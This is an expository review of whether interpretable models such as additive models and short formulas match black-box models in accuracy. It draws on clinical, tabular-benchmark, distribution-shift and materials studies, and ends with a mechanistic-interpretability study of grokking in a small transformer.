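The evidence so far covers only two problems, pneumonia and readmission, and the team that tested the additive models had also helped to develop them. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*, collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies of clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC between the two methods was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning's advantage was enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of complex models in medicine may therefore come from weak study designs, such as tests that favour the more flexible method.

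The review leaves open the possibility that complex models sometimes help. Its margin of error allows a difference of three or four points either way at an AUC of 0.75. The median study had only 1,250 patients, which is few for a flexible model. The review also counted single classification trees as machine learning, so it did not compare readable models with black boxes.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares the models more directly, using additive models without pairwise terms. On the pneumonia data, averaged over five random splits, an explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.848 for boosted trees that could combine inputs and 0.845 for a random forest. These differences are about as large as the variation between splits. But on 24,508 intensive-care patients, the random forest had an AUC of 0.860 and the additive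 model only 0.834. The readable model was less accurate there, though pairwise terms might have recovered some of the difference. Across larger collections of datasets, additive models usually rank close to the best black boxes.

### When the curves mislead

Pairwise terms make an additive model harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from bicycle rentals, in which a reader has to combine one curve and seven coloured maps to see the effect of the time of day. It proposes drawing several curves for an input instead, such as one for working days and another for days off. On the rental data, this closed 83% of the gap in error between a model with one curve per input and a model with pairwise terms. For the hospital data above, the pairwise terms added less than 0.004 to the AUC, so a model without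 them would predict almost as well.

A more serious difficulty is that equally accurate models can have contradictory curves. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of additive model to the Broward records. One showed almost no effect of race on reoffending and another showed a strong effect, yet their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743. Each training step for the first model updated whichever curve would reduce the error most, so the model relied on a few strong inputs. If those inputs are correlated with race, a model can capture racial differences through them while its race curve stays flat. A reader who took the flat curve as evidence that the data contained no racial bias could be badly wrong.

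The shape of a curve also depends on the method. In the intensive-care data, tree-based models showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above such thresholds. Smooth-curve models missed the dips. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The treatment explanation is plausible, but some of the pattern may come from the trees. The software's default settings also matter. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a change to the training procedure in February 2024 can improve accuracy but may also alter the curves.

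Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why correlated inputs make these models hard to interpret. Suppose two inputs always have the same value x. A model with the curves 2x and 0 makes exactly the same predictions as one with the curves 5x and −3x, but the second input appears to lower the risk only in the second model. Real inputs are rarely identical, but closely related ones cause nearly the same problem. In one of their simulations, replacing an input that directly affected the outcome with one that affected it only indirectly raised the model's typical error just from 0.528 to 0.539, so accuracy was little help in identifying the correct explanation.

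The four overlapping counts of hospital stays in the readmission model have this problem, since the data do little to determine how their shared effect should be divided among them. The problem also makes the asthma curve harder to repair. Wheezing is one of the other 45 inputs in the pneumonia model, and asthma patients often wheeze. If boosting has divided the benefit of intensive care between the two curves, removing the asthma curve leaves part of the error in place. Removing the asthma input and refitting the model could make this worse, because the wheezing curve might then absorb the asthma curve's share.

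## Comparisons across hundreds of tabular datasets

Results from one or two hospital datasets may not hold elsewhere, and anyone can find a few datasets that suit a favourite method. Such selection is harder in a comparison across many datasets, although the choice of datasets, competing methods and measures still affects the results.

### Seven additive models against seven common ones

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model, which sum one curve per input, with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched widely for good settings and completed 68,500 runs, about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

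This result counts only against a strict trade-off, meaning one that holds on every dataset. A readable model that matches the best black box on some datasets is enough to refute that claim, even if it does much worse on others. A trade-off may therefore still exist on some datasets.

Kruschel and colleagues assessed interpretability themselves, by examining the models' visual output. Three of the six had also helped to develop IGANN, one of the two additive models that came out best on accuracy and interpretability together. Billa and colleagues object in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that the criteria gave counter-intuitive results, such as a low rank for decision trees. The objection is fair for small trees, which most people can follow, but a tree with hundreds of leaves would deserve a low rank. A score for a whole type of model ignores this difference in size.

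### A ranking in regression but not in classification

Billa and colleagues compared only readable models, to see which predicted best. They did not try to score readability across different types of model because they saw no objective way to do it. They used 12 methods, four of them for both numerical and yes-or-no outcomes, for a total of 16 combinations of method and task.

Billa and colleagues started with a public collection of 450 datasets. After removing artificial data and datasets with too many missing values, they had 137 with numerical outcomes (regression) and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes (classification). They split each dataset four times, using half of the cases to fit the models, a quarter to choose settings and a quarter for testing. They tried up to 50 settings per model and favoured small models, limiting decision trees to a depth of six questions.

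In regression, a clear order emerged:

1. The explainable boosting machine, the additive model from the pneumonia work, ranked first.
2. Three methods followed: symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula; IGANN, which uses neural networks to draw its curves; and a linear model with added squares and products of the inputs.
3. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods came last.

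Symbolic regression did well, with an R² that did not differ significantly from that of the explainable boosting machine. But it fell behind on larger datasets, where its formulas stayed very short. Billa and colleagues ruled out a lack of computing time and suspect that the method penalises complexity too heavily. This fits the theory that restricting models to simple ones reduces accuracy more as the data grow.

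In classification, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated within each class, did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which of two methods would do better on a dataset from features such as its size and how closely its classes were mixed. This worked for most pairs of methods in regression but hardly at all in classification.

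They attribute the contrast to differences between datasets in how classes overlap. It may also have more ordinary causes. The regression test had more datasets, which makes differences easier to detect, and it included two formula-based methods that the classification test lacked. Yes-or-no answers can also hide differences between predicted probabilities, but this is probably not the main cause, because Billa and colleagues found no clear ranking with the Brier score either.

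### Shifted test data and training time

Billa and colleagues repeated the tests on data that differed from the training data. In regression, they sorted the cases by outcome, trained on three quarters of the range and tested on the remaining quarter. In classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two.

The three best regression methods still ranked highest. Decision trees and the linear model with squares and products fell in the ranking, while LASSO, a linear model that drops weak inputs, held up better. The trees fell because a regression tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, so it can never predict a value above the highest outcome in its training data. The classification methods were as hard to rank as before. These data shifts are artificial, since real changes rarely remove exactly one quarter of the outcomes.

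Billa and colleagues also describe an "interpretability tax" in computing time. Optimal trees were smaller than greedy ones and about as accurate, but finding them took much longer, as described earlier. IGANN was the slowest method apart from symbolic regression, which by design used all the time allowed. But LASSO, which also produces sparse models, was among the fastest. Each final fit was limited to five minutes on one processor core, so a hospital that fits a model once a year would hardly notice the extra time.

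Every method in the study was readable, so the study cannot measure how much accuracy people give up by avoiding black boxes. Accuracy and readability did conflict among the linear models, where adding squares and products of the variables improved accuracy but left many more terms to read.

### The gap to tuned black boxes

TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, includes both kinds of model. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched it with 16 models and 51 datasets. They tried the default settings and, for most models, up to 200 random ones, and repeated each test on 9 to 30 splits of the data. The explainable boosting machine was the only modern readable model, and its developers supplied its range of settings.

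They measure the gap as the share of a model's error that switching to the best model for that dataset would remove. If a model's error is 10 and the best model's is 8, the gap is 20%. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The table shows averages over all 51 datasets, after tuning and after combining versions of each model with different settings.

| Model | Error that the best model would remove |
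|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 30.6% |

As a rough conversion, the additive model's error was about 7% higher than the boosted trees' and 9% higher than the neural network's. If the boosted trees had an AUC of 0.85, the additive model's would be about 0.84. The additive model matched the random forest, which Breiman had rated A+ for prediction. Combining several additive models makes them harder to read, but it helped little, since the figure with a single choice of settings was 15.0%.

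The average hides how much closer the additive model came to LightGBM on yes-or-no outcomes than on numerical ones. On the 30 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, its AUC was within 0.01 of LightGBM's on 27, and equal or higher on ten. Its error on the median dataset was about 2% higher. On the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes, its median error was 10% higher. Billa and colleagues found the same contrast among readable models, so the choice of model seems to matter more in regression.

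### Does noise explain where the gap is small?

Rudin and her colleagues write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that on tabular data "most machine learning algorithms tend to perform similarly". Her explanation is that complex models have little to gain when outcomes are noisy. Erickson and colleagues publish scores for each dataset, which allow a test of this. In the table below, higher AUC and lower error are better, and the last column is the standard deviation of the scores across splits.

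| Outcome | Measure | Additive | LightGBM | Best of the 16 | Variation between splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a home-equity loan | AUC | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.005 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 | 0.02 |
| Accepting a shop or restaurant coupon | AUC | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.006 |
| Airline customer's satisfaction | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.001 |
| Strength of concrete | Error | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 | 0.4 |
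| Noise made by an aerofoil | Error | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.1 |
| Property of a protein's structure | Error | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 0.03 |

Most of the results support Rudin. Loan default and diabetes are hard for every model to predict, and the additive model performed about as well as the best model on both. Airline satisfaction is almost completely predictable from the recorded inputs, and the additive model's error was nearly three times LightGBM's (0.014 against 0.005), although the AUCs look close. On contaminants in hazelnut spread, which are also highly predictable, the additive model nearly matched LightGBM, but its error was three times that of the best model (0.024 against 0.008). The largest gaps in regression were mostly on physical measurements, such as the noise from an aerofoil, where a complex model has a precise pattern to learn.

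The coupon data, which come from a 2017 paper on readable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote, are an exception. No model predicted people's choices well, yet the additive model's AUC was 0.045 below the best. Whether someone accepts a coupon plausibly depends on combinations of facts, such as the type of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car. A sum of curves with a few pairwise terms may miss many such combinations. The additive model was also about 0.04 below the best on two other datasets with modest AUCs, one about software defects and the other about employees' access to computer systems.

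These cases support Rudin's condition that the simpler class of models must be able to represent the pattern, however noisy the data. Concrete strength is the reverse case. It is a physical measurement that a linear model predicts poorly, with an error of 8.15, but the additive model came within 4% of LightGBM. A modest AUC is an imperfect sign of noise, because there may be a pattern that no model has captured yet.

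### Pretrained models for tables

Since 2025, the strongest alternatives to readable models have been pretrained ones. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial tables before it is used on real data. To predict a new case, it takes that case and the labelled cases from the user's table as input, and outputs an answer without further training. This process produces no separate model of the user's data that someone could inspect. Each prediction depends on all the labelled cases at once and on what the network learned from the artificial tables.

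In the 2025 results, the second version of TabPFN led on small datasets but could handle at most 10,000 training cases. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, report results on the same 51 datasets for newer models, including their own TabFM, a pretrained Google network with about 409 million parameters. Their table does not include the additive model, but both sets of results include RealMLP with tuned settings. In 2025, the tuned additive model's typical error was about 7% above RealMLP's in classification and 13% above it in regression. Multiplying these gaps by those between RealMLP and the newer models gives a rough estimate of how the additive model would compare with them.

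| Model | Typical error, classification (TabFM = 100) | Typical error, regression (TabFM = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 100 | 100 |
| TabPFN-3 | 110 | 101 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 121 | 104 |
| Additive model, tuned (estimate) | 130 | 117 |

Black-box models have therefore pulled further ahead since 2025, and they are still improving quickly. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a TabArena leaderboard with 99 entries, on which the paper's pretrained model beats TabPFN-3 but ranks only 11th.

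The typical errors behind the 30% gap in classification are geometric means, so a fall in error from 0.010 to 0.005 affects them as much as a fall from 0.30 to 0.15. A few almost perfectly predictable datasets can therefore account for much of the gap. An improvement of that size is unlikely on a noisy problem such as loan default.

Pretrained models have an advantage on loan data, but it may be small. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 credit-default datasets, but that count doesn't show how large the lead was. On the three large credit-default datasets in the 2025 TabArena results, the best of the 16 models beat the additive model by 0.002 to 0.004 AUC. Even a gain that small might be worthwhile for a lender with millions of customers.

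### How a comparison can mislead

The conflict between generalisation and explainability can seem to disappear when an explainable model is compared with untuned rivals. In the 2025 results, LightGBM had 13.3% of its error left to remove with default settings and 8.3% after tuning and combining. A researcher who compared the tuned additive model (14.4%) with default LightGBM would have found them almost equal. Against an untuned random forest (21.0%), the additive model would have looked clearly better.

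Researchers can also put the readable model at a disadvantage by restricting it. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compared models on 55 datasets but ran the explainable boosting machine without pairwise terms to save computing time, and the paper acknowledges that this may understate its performance. Billa and colleagues think the same restriction explains why IGANN was more accurate than the explainable boosting machine in the paper that introduced IGANN.

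Many of the standard datasets are poor tests. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The rest included many duplicate, tiny, or artificial datasets, including 118 generated from physics equations. At least 16 were images of handwritten digits or letters, which nobody would now treat as tables. Only four of the 142 tiny datasets they could date were from after 2010. Tiny datasets favour simple models because complex models have too few cases to learn from. Data generated from a formula favour methods that can express that formula.

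The measure can also make a gap look small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If predictive power means the reduction in error compared with guessing, a simple model can achieve 90% of the best model's predictive power and still make 30% more mistakes. For example, guessing might be wrong 40% of the time, the best model 10% and the simple model 13%.

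Rankings, by contrast, can make a tiny gap look large. TabArena's main score is Elo, a chess rating that counts which model wins each comparison but not by how much. LightGBM's 240-point lead over the additive model in 2025 means it should win about 80% of the time, yet the two differed by less than 0.01 in AUC on most of the yes-or-no datasets.

A few datasets can dominate an average. LightGBM's average lead in AUC on the 30 yes-or-no datasets was about 0.004, and the coupon data alone contributed a third of it. Using a different model instead of LightGBM would reduce AUC by far more than the average on a problem like the coupon one, but by almost nothing on most others.

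Chance differences between splits are another source of error. The additive model's lead of 0.003 over LightGBM on diabetes is much smaller than the variation between splits, so a study with a single split could easily have found the opposite. A difference smaller than this variation can still be real, because some splits contain harder cases that lower every model's score. Erickson and colleagues therefore compare models split by split and test whether one is consistently better.

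Finally, benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they leave out gains from improving it, like those Rudin reported from correcting the electrical-grid records. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could change their ranking. The only evidence in these results on the effect of better features favours black boxes. When Kong and colleagues had a language model write new features for each dataset, TabFM's typical error fell by another 4% in classification and 3% in regression. They did not try the same features with an additive model, which might have gained more, because a well-chosen feature can combine inputs in ways that the model's curves cannot.

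## Prediction in new places and conditions

Nearly all the tests described so far used training and test cases from the same source. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records showed the weakness of that design. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later applied to, which can arise when the new data come from a different hospital, a later year or a new kind of material.

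A model interpolates when it predicts cases that lie among its training cases, and extrapolates when it predicts cases beyond them. Suppose the true outcome is twice the input, and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 10. For an input of 15, a straight line fitted to these data correctly predicts 30, while a random forest predicts only about 20, because regression trees cannot predict above the highest outcome in their training data. But if the true outcome stops rising at an input of 10, the forest's prediction is right and the line's is 10 too high. A simple model therefore extrapolates well only if the true relationship keeps the form the model assumes.

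### One formula against a forest and a network

Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, measured how much accuracy a very simple model loses in each situation. They used nine science and engineering datasets, with outcomes such as the strength of concrete, the melting points of compounds and the weight of fish. Their model was a linear regression with one input, so it had only a slope and an intercept. The input was itself a formula, which a program found by random search.

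The program first made variants of each original input, such as its square, its square root, its reciprocal and its logarithm. It then multiplied together between two and five randomly chosen variants, and repeated this 500,000 times. It kept the product with the highest squared correlation with the outcome in a validation set, separate from the training and test cases. One of the formulas it found for the strength of concrete was

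√cement × days^(1/4) / (√(fine aggregate) × water^(3/2))

The formula for concrete strength had a squared correlation with strength of 0.67, compared with 0.24 for the best original input. An engineer can see from the formula that cement and time make concrete stronger and water makes it weaker. Other formulas are short but harder to interpret. The one for melting points combines columns of the periodic table, valence electrons and crystal symmetry in a way that has no obvious physical meaning, and the search did not require the units to make sense.

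Muckley and colleagues tested interpolation by splitting each dataset at random. They tested extrapolation by grouping cases with similar inputs into three to ten clusters and assigning whole clusters to training, validation or testing, so that the test cases came from a region the training data did not cover. They made ten splits of each kind and compared the formula with a random forest and a neural network, which both used all the original inputs. The error in the table is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the test outcomes, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average test outcome.

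| | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, one formula | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Median error, black boxes | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Comparisons the black boxes won | 87% | 60% |

The gap nearly closed in extrapolation because the black boxes became much worse, not because the formula improved. Neither did well, since at these error rates the formula accounted for about a third of the variation in outcomes and the black boxes for about 40%. The result also varied by dataset. The formula almost always predicted better than the black boxes on fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, where its predictions followed the outcome very closely.

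The extrapolation test favoured the formula in one respect. The validation cases came from separate clusters, so the search selected formulas that held outside the training region, while the black boxes never used those cases. When Muckley and colleagues gave the black boxes the formula as an extra input, their extrapolation usually improved or stayed the same. The black boxes also ran with default settings. Muckley and colleagues defend this by arguing that tuning often improves interpolation while worsening extrapolation, but they did not test tuned versions.

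### New materials and missing regions

Models can sometimes predict new kinds of cases without extrapolating. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) describes more than 700 tests on materials whose chemistry or crystal symmetry was absent from the training data. Many kinds of model, including simple boosted trees, did well on most of the tests, because most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. A complex model can probably keep its usual advantage in such tests. In the tests where models did badly, most materials lay outside those regions, and adding training data helped little or even made predictions worse.

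The shifted-data tests in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable models only with one another. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, compared an additive model with pairwise terms against LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. They cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset and used it as the test set. A search program moved the region to make it as hard as possible for a third model to predict. They then dropped datasets on which both models failed or both predicted the region easily, leaving 22.

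R² fell less for the additive model than for LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets. On concrete strength, for example, it fell by 0.19 for the additive model and 0.46 for LightGBM. The average difference between the two falls was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than 60% of that, and the median difference was 0.12.

These results probably make the additive model look somewhat better than it is. For most datasets, the third model was a nearest-neighbour method, which averages nearby training cases much as trees do, so the regions where it predicted poorly may be especially hard for LightGBM. The additive model is also harder to read than the one for pneumonia, because Dimitriadis and colleagues included a term for every pair of inputs, which means 190 pair terms for 20 inputs.

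Simplicity can help a model extrapolate without making it readable. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) predicted the energy needed to form a compound in two ways. They passed crystal structures through three pretrained neural networks, which they left unchanged, and fitted a much simpler regression to the outputs. They also trained a single network as a whole. On a random split, the two approaches were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.055 electronvolts per atom for the regression and 0.063 for the single network. When the test compounds had energies outside the training range, the errors were 0.205 for the regression and 0.378 for the single network, whose predictions stayed close to its training range.

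Some of this gain may come from using three networks instead of one. The result also can't be read like the concrete formula, because the inputs to the regression are the internal quantities of neural networks.

### When a learned curve does not carry over

These extrapolation tests moved the inputs to a new region. A model can also fail when the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome has changed. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves when a linear model will beat a flexible one in this situation.

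Suppose the best possible prediction from the inputs X is ℓ(X) + g_s(X) in the old environment and ℓ(X) + g_t(X) in the new one. The linear part, ℓ, is the same in both. The nonlinear parts, g_s and g_t, contain the curves, thresholds and interactions. The linear model predicts ℓ, and the flexible model, which has learned the old environment perfectly, predicts ℓ + g_s. The notation ||g||² means the average of g(X)² over all cases, and ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ means the average of g_s(X) × g_t(X).

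In the new environment, the linear model misses g_t, and the flexible model is off by g_t − g_s. Their mean squared errors are therefore

linear: ||g_t||² + noise

flexible: ||g_t − g_s||² + noise = ||g_t||² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩ + ||g_s||² + noise

Subtracting the first from the second gives the flexible model's extra error:

||g_s||² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩

For example, suppose that ||g_s||² is 4 and that a share a of the old nonlinear part carries over, so that g_t = a × g_s. The flexible model's extra error is then 4 − 8a. Its error is 2 higher than the other model's if a quarter carries over, equal if half does, and 2 lower if three quarters do. In the old environment its error is 4 lower whatever the value of a, so a test there cannot show which model will do better elsewhere.

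This result, which Lin and colleagues call Proposition 1, rests on four assumptions:

1. The inputs have the same distribution in both environments.
2. The same set of linear rules is available in both.
3. The two environments share the linear part, and the nonlinear parts have no linear component left in them.
4. The noise averages zero whatever the inputs are.

It also assumes that both models have learned their parts without error. With limited data, the flexible model usually has the larger estimation error, which raises the break-even point. If its estimation error exceeds the linear model's by 1 in the example above, more than 62.5% of the nonlinear part has to carry over for the flexible model to predict better. This calculation also assumes that the estimation errors are unrelated to what each model misses in the new environment, which Lin and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

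The proposition cannot explain the results of the cluster tests by Muckley and colleagues, because the inputs changed in those tests and the first assumption rules that out. It fits cases in which an unrecorded factor matters. Suppose a hospital does not record how ill its patients look, but its doctors order certain combinations of tests for those who look worst. A flexible model can use those combinations as a stand-in for how ill a patient looks. This no longer works at a hospital that gives everyone the same tests, even though the illness is just as dangerous there.

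Lin and colleagues warn that a linear relationship can be spurious too. The logistic regression for pneumonia, for example, had learned the asthma pattern. Restricting a model to linear relationships helps only when the nonlinear ones it leaves out change between settings. If a nonlinear relationship holds everywhere, leaving it out makes the predictions worse.

The same algebra applies if ℓ is an additive model instead of a linear one, and g is the interactions it leaves out. An additive model could therefore keep the stable curves and lose only the unstable interactions, and Lin and colleagues mention such models as a compromise. They advise holding out whole hospitals, regions or periods for testing, and checking how much of the gain from each added curve or interaction remains in the held-out data.

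### An X-ray network that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that the network relied on where its images came from. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

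Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues tested the network on each source separately, so that recognising the source could not help. Its AUC was lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

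Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of the two institutions an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. It used, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have stopped the network from recognising the source, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify where it came from.

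To test whether the pneumonia network used the source institution to make predictions, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each institution. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the institutions.

| Patients with pneumonia | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
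| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the source predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed at familiar hospitals, but this improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the gaps between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals in the two unbalanced rows are too large to be due to chance.

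The network did well on new X-rays from the same hospitals, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. The problem was also hard to notice, because the network had about seven million parameters and Zech and colleagues consider the available methods for finding out what drives its predictions inexact. They had to look through the images to discover that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours.

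*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports the same problem for COVID-19, where networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Networks trained on images from one region did no better when tested elsewhere, although the researchers had expected single-region data to contain fewer misleading cues.

Training a network to rely less on the background of an image can slightly improve its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, trained a network on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. On every fifth pass through the data, they calculated a map of the parts of each image that most affected the answer. If the peak of the map fell outside the object, they suppressed the network's signals from the background.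 Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 62.0% with this correction and 61.9% without it. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, such as paintings and sketches, accuracy rose by 2.56% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 51.3%.

People also preferred the corrected network's maps on 81% of the images for which a majority favoured one network's map. That figure is probably too high for images in general, because Zunino and colleagues showed people only images on which the corrected network's map already scored better on an automatic measure. Still, the explanations improved without any loss of accuracy, either in the training conditions or in new ones.

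### Large pretrained models

Some complex models maintain their performance better than simple ones when conditions change. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, pretrained a network on Stanford's hospital records to predict each patient's medical codes for the next day. They fitted logistic regressions to the network's outputs to predict outcomes such as admission to intensive care. For comparison, they also fitted logistic regressions directly to the codes, with a yes-or-no input for each diagnosis, drug or test in each of several time windows.

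Both kinds of model were trained on data from patients admitted between 2009 and 2012. For the outcomes that were harder to predict by 2017–2021, AUC fell by an average of 3% with the pretrained network and 7% without it. AUC fell more with the network for one outcome, return to hospital within 30 days (7.3%, compared with 4.4% for the simpler model). Results were also mixed for the reliability of the predicted probabilities.

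This comparison shows that a large network need not be more fragile than a linear model. Guo and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a whole patient population captures relationships between codes that are more stable over time than the link between any single code and an outcome. The comparison is not quite between a readable model and a black box, because the direct regression, though simple in form, has far too many weights for a doctor to take in.

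Their test covered a change of time period at one institution. Moving a model to another institution may be harder. According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), pretrained models for health records routinely lose substantial accuracy when they are moved between institutions.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models for tabular data, including TabPFN-3 and TabFM. In one test, the models learned to predict voter turnout outside the American South and then predicted it in the South. In the others, the test cases differed from the training cases in household poverty or the share of borrowers who repaid. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, and models that did better on familiar cases tended to do better on unfamiliar ones.

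Loza and colleagues did not include a readable model, but they note that earlier research found the same tendency among older kinds of models for tabular data. If it extends to readable models, a readable model that is less accurate on familiar cases will usually be less accurate on unfamiliar ones too. That seems to contradict the results of Muckley and colleagues, whose black-box models lost most of their accuracy advantage on unfamiliar cases. The size of the shift may explain the difference. Voters in the South resemble other voters in most respects, while the cluster tests removed whole regions of the data.

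Pretrained models do not always predict better than simple ones. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five large pretrained models and two other deep networks on predicting how altering one or two genes changes the activity of a cell's other genes. None of the seven beat deliberately simple baselines. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, lists several other comparisons with the same result for genes whose alteration was not in the training data. It also cites newer comparisons in which pretrained models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

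## Networks that first memorise and then learn the rule

In most of the examples so far, overfitting showed only in a model's errors on new data. A small neural network trained on arithmetic can first memorise its training data and later generalise almost perfectly. Researchers can examine its weights at both stages to see whether it becomes easier to explain when it stops overfitting.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 wraps round to 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113), about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

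The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. At frequency k, the number n sits at kn/113 of a full turn. With k = 1, the angles for 100 and 50 add up to 150/113 of a turn, which is the same position as 37/113.

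Let w = 2πk/113. The network turns the two numbers, a and b, into sines and cosines, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

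With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network added up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

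Nanda and colleagues checked this description in several ways. Sums of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. The strongest evidence came from altering the network. Deleting everything in the output except the five frequencies reduced the test loss by 70%. Deleting the parts of the neurons' signals that carried those frequencies raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. These results suggest that the description leaves out mostly noise.

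### From memorised pairs to the rule

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on them at each point in training. They removed the frequencies from the output and recalculated the error on the training pairs. The error should change little if the network has only memorised those pairs.

| Phase | Epochs | Training error | Training error without the five frequencies | Test error |
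|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

The network therefore built the rule thousands of epochs before its test error fell. Noise from the memorised solution masked the general one until the cleanup phase, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rule needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint.

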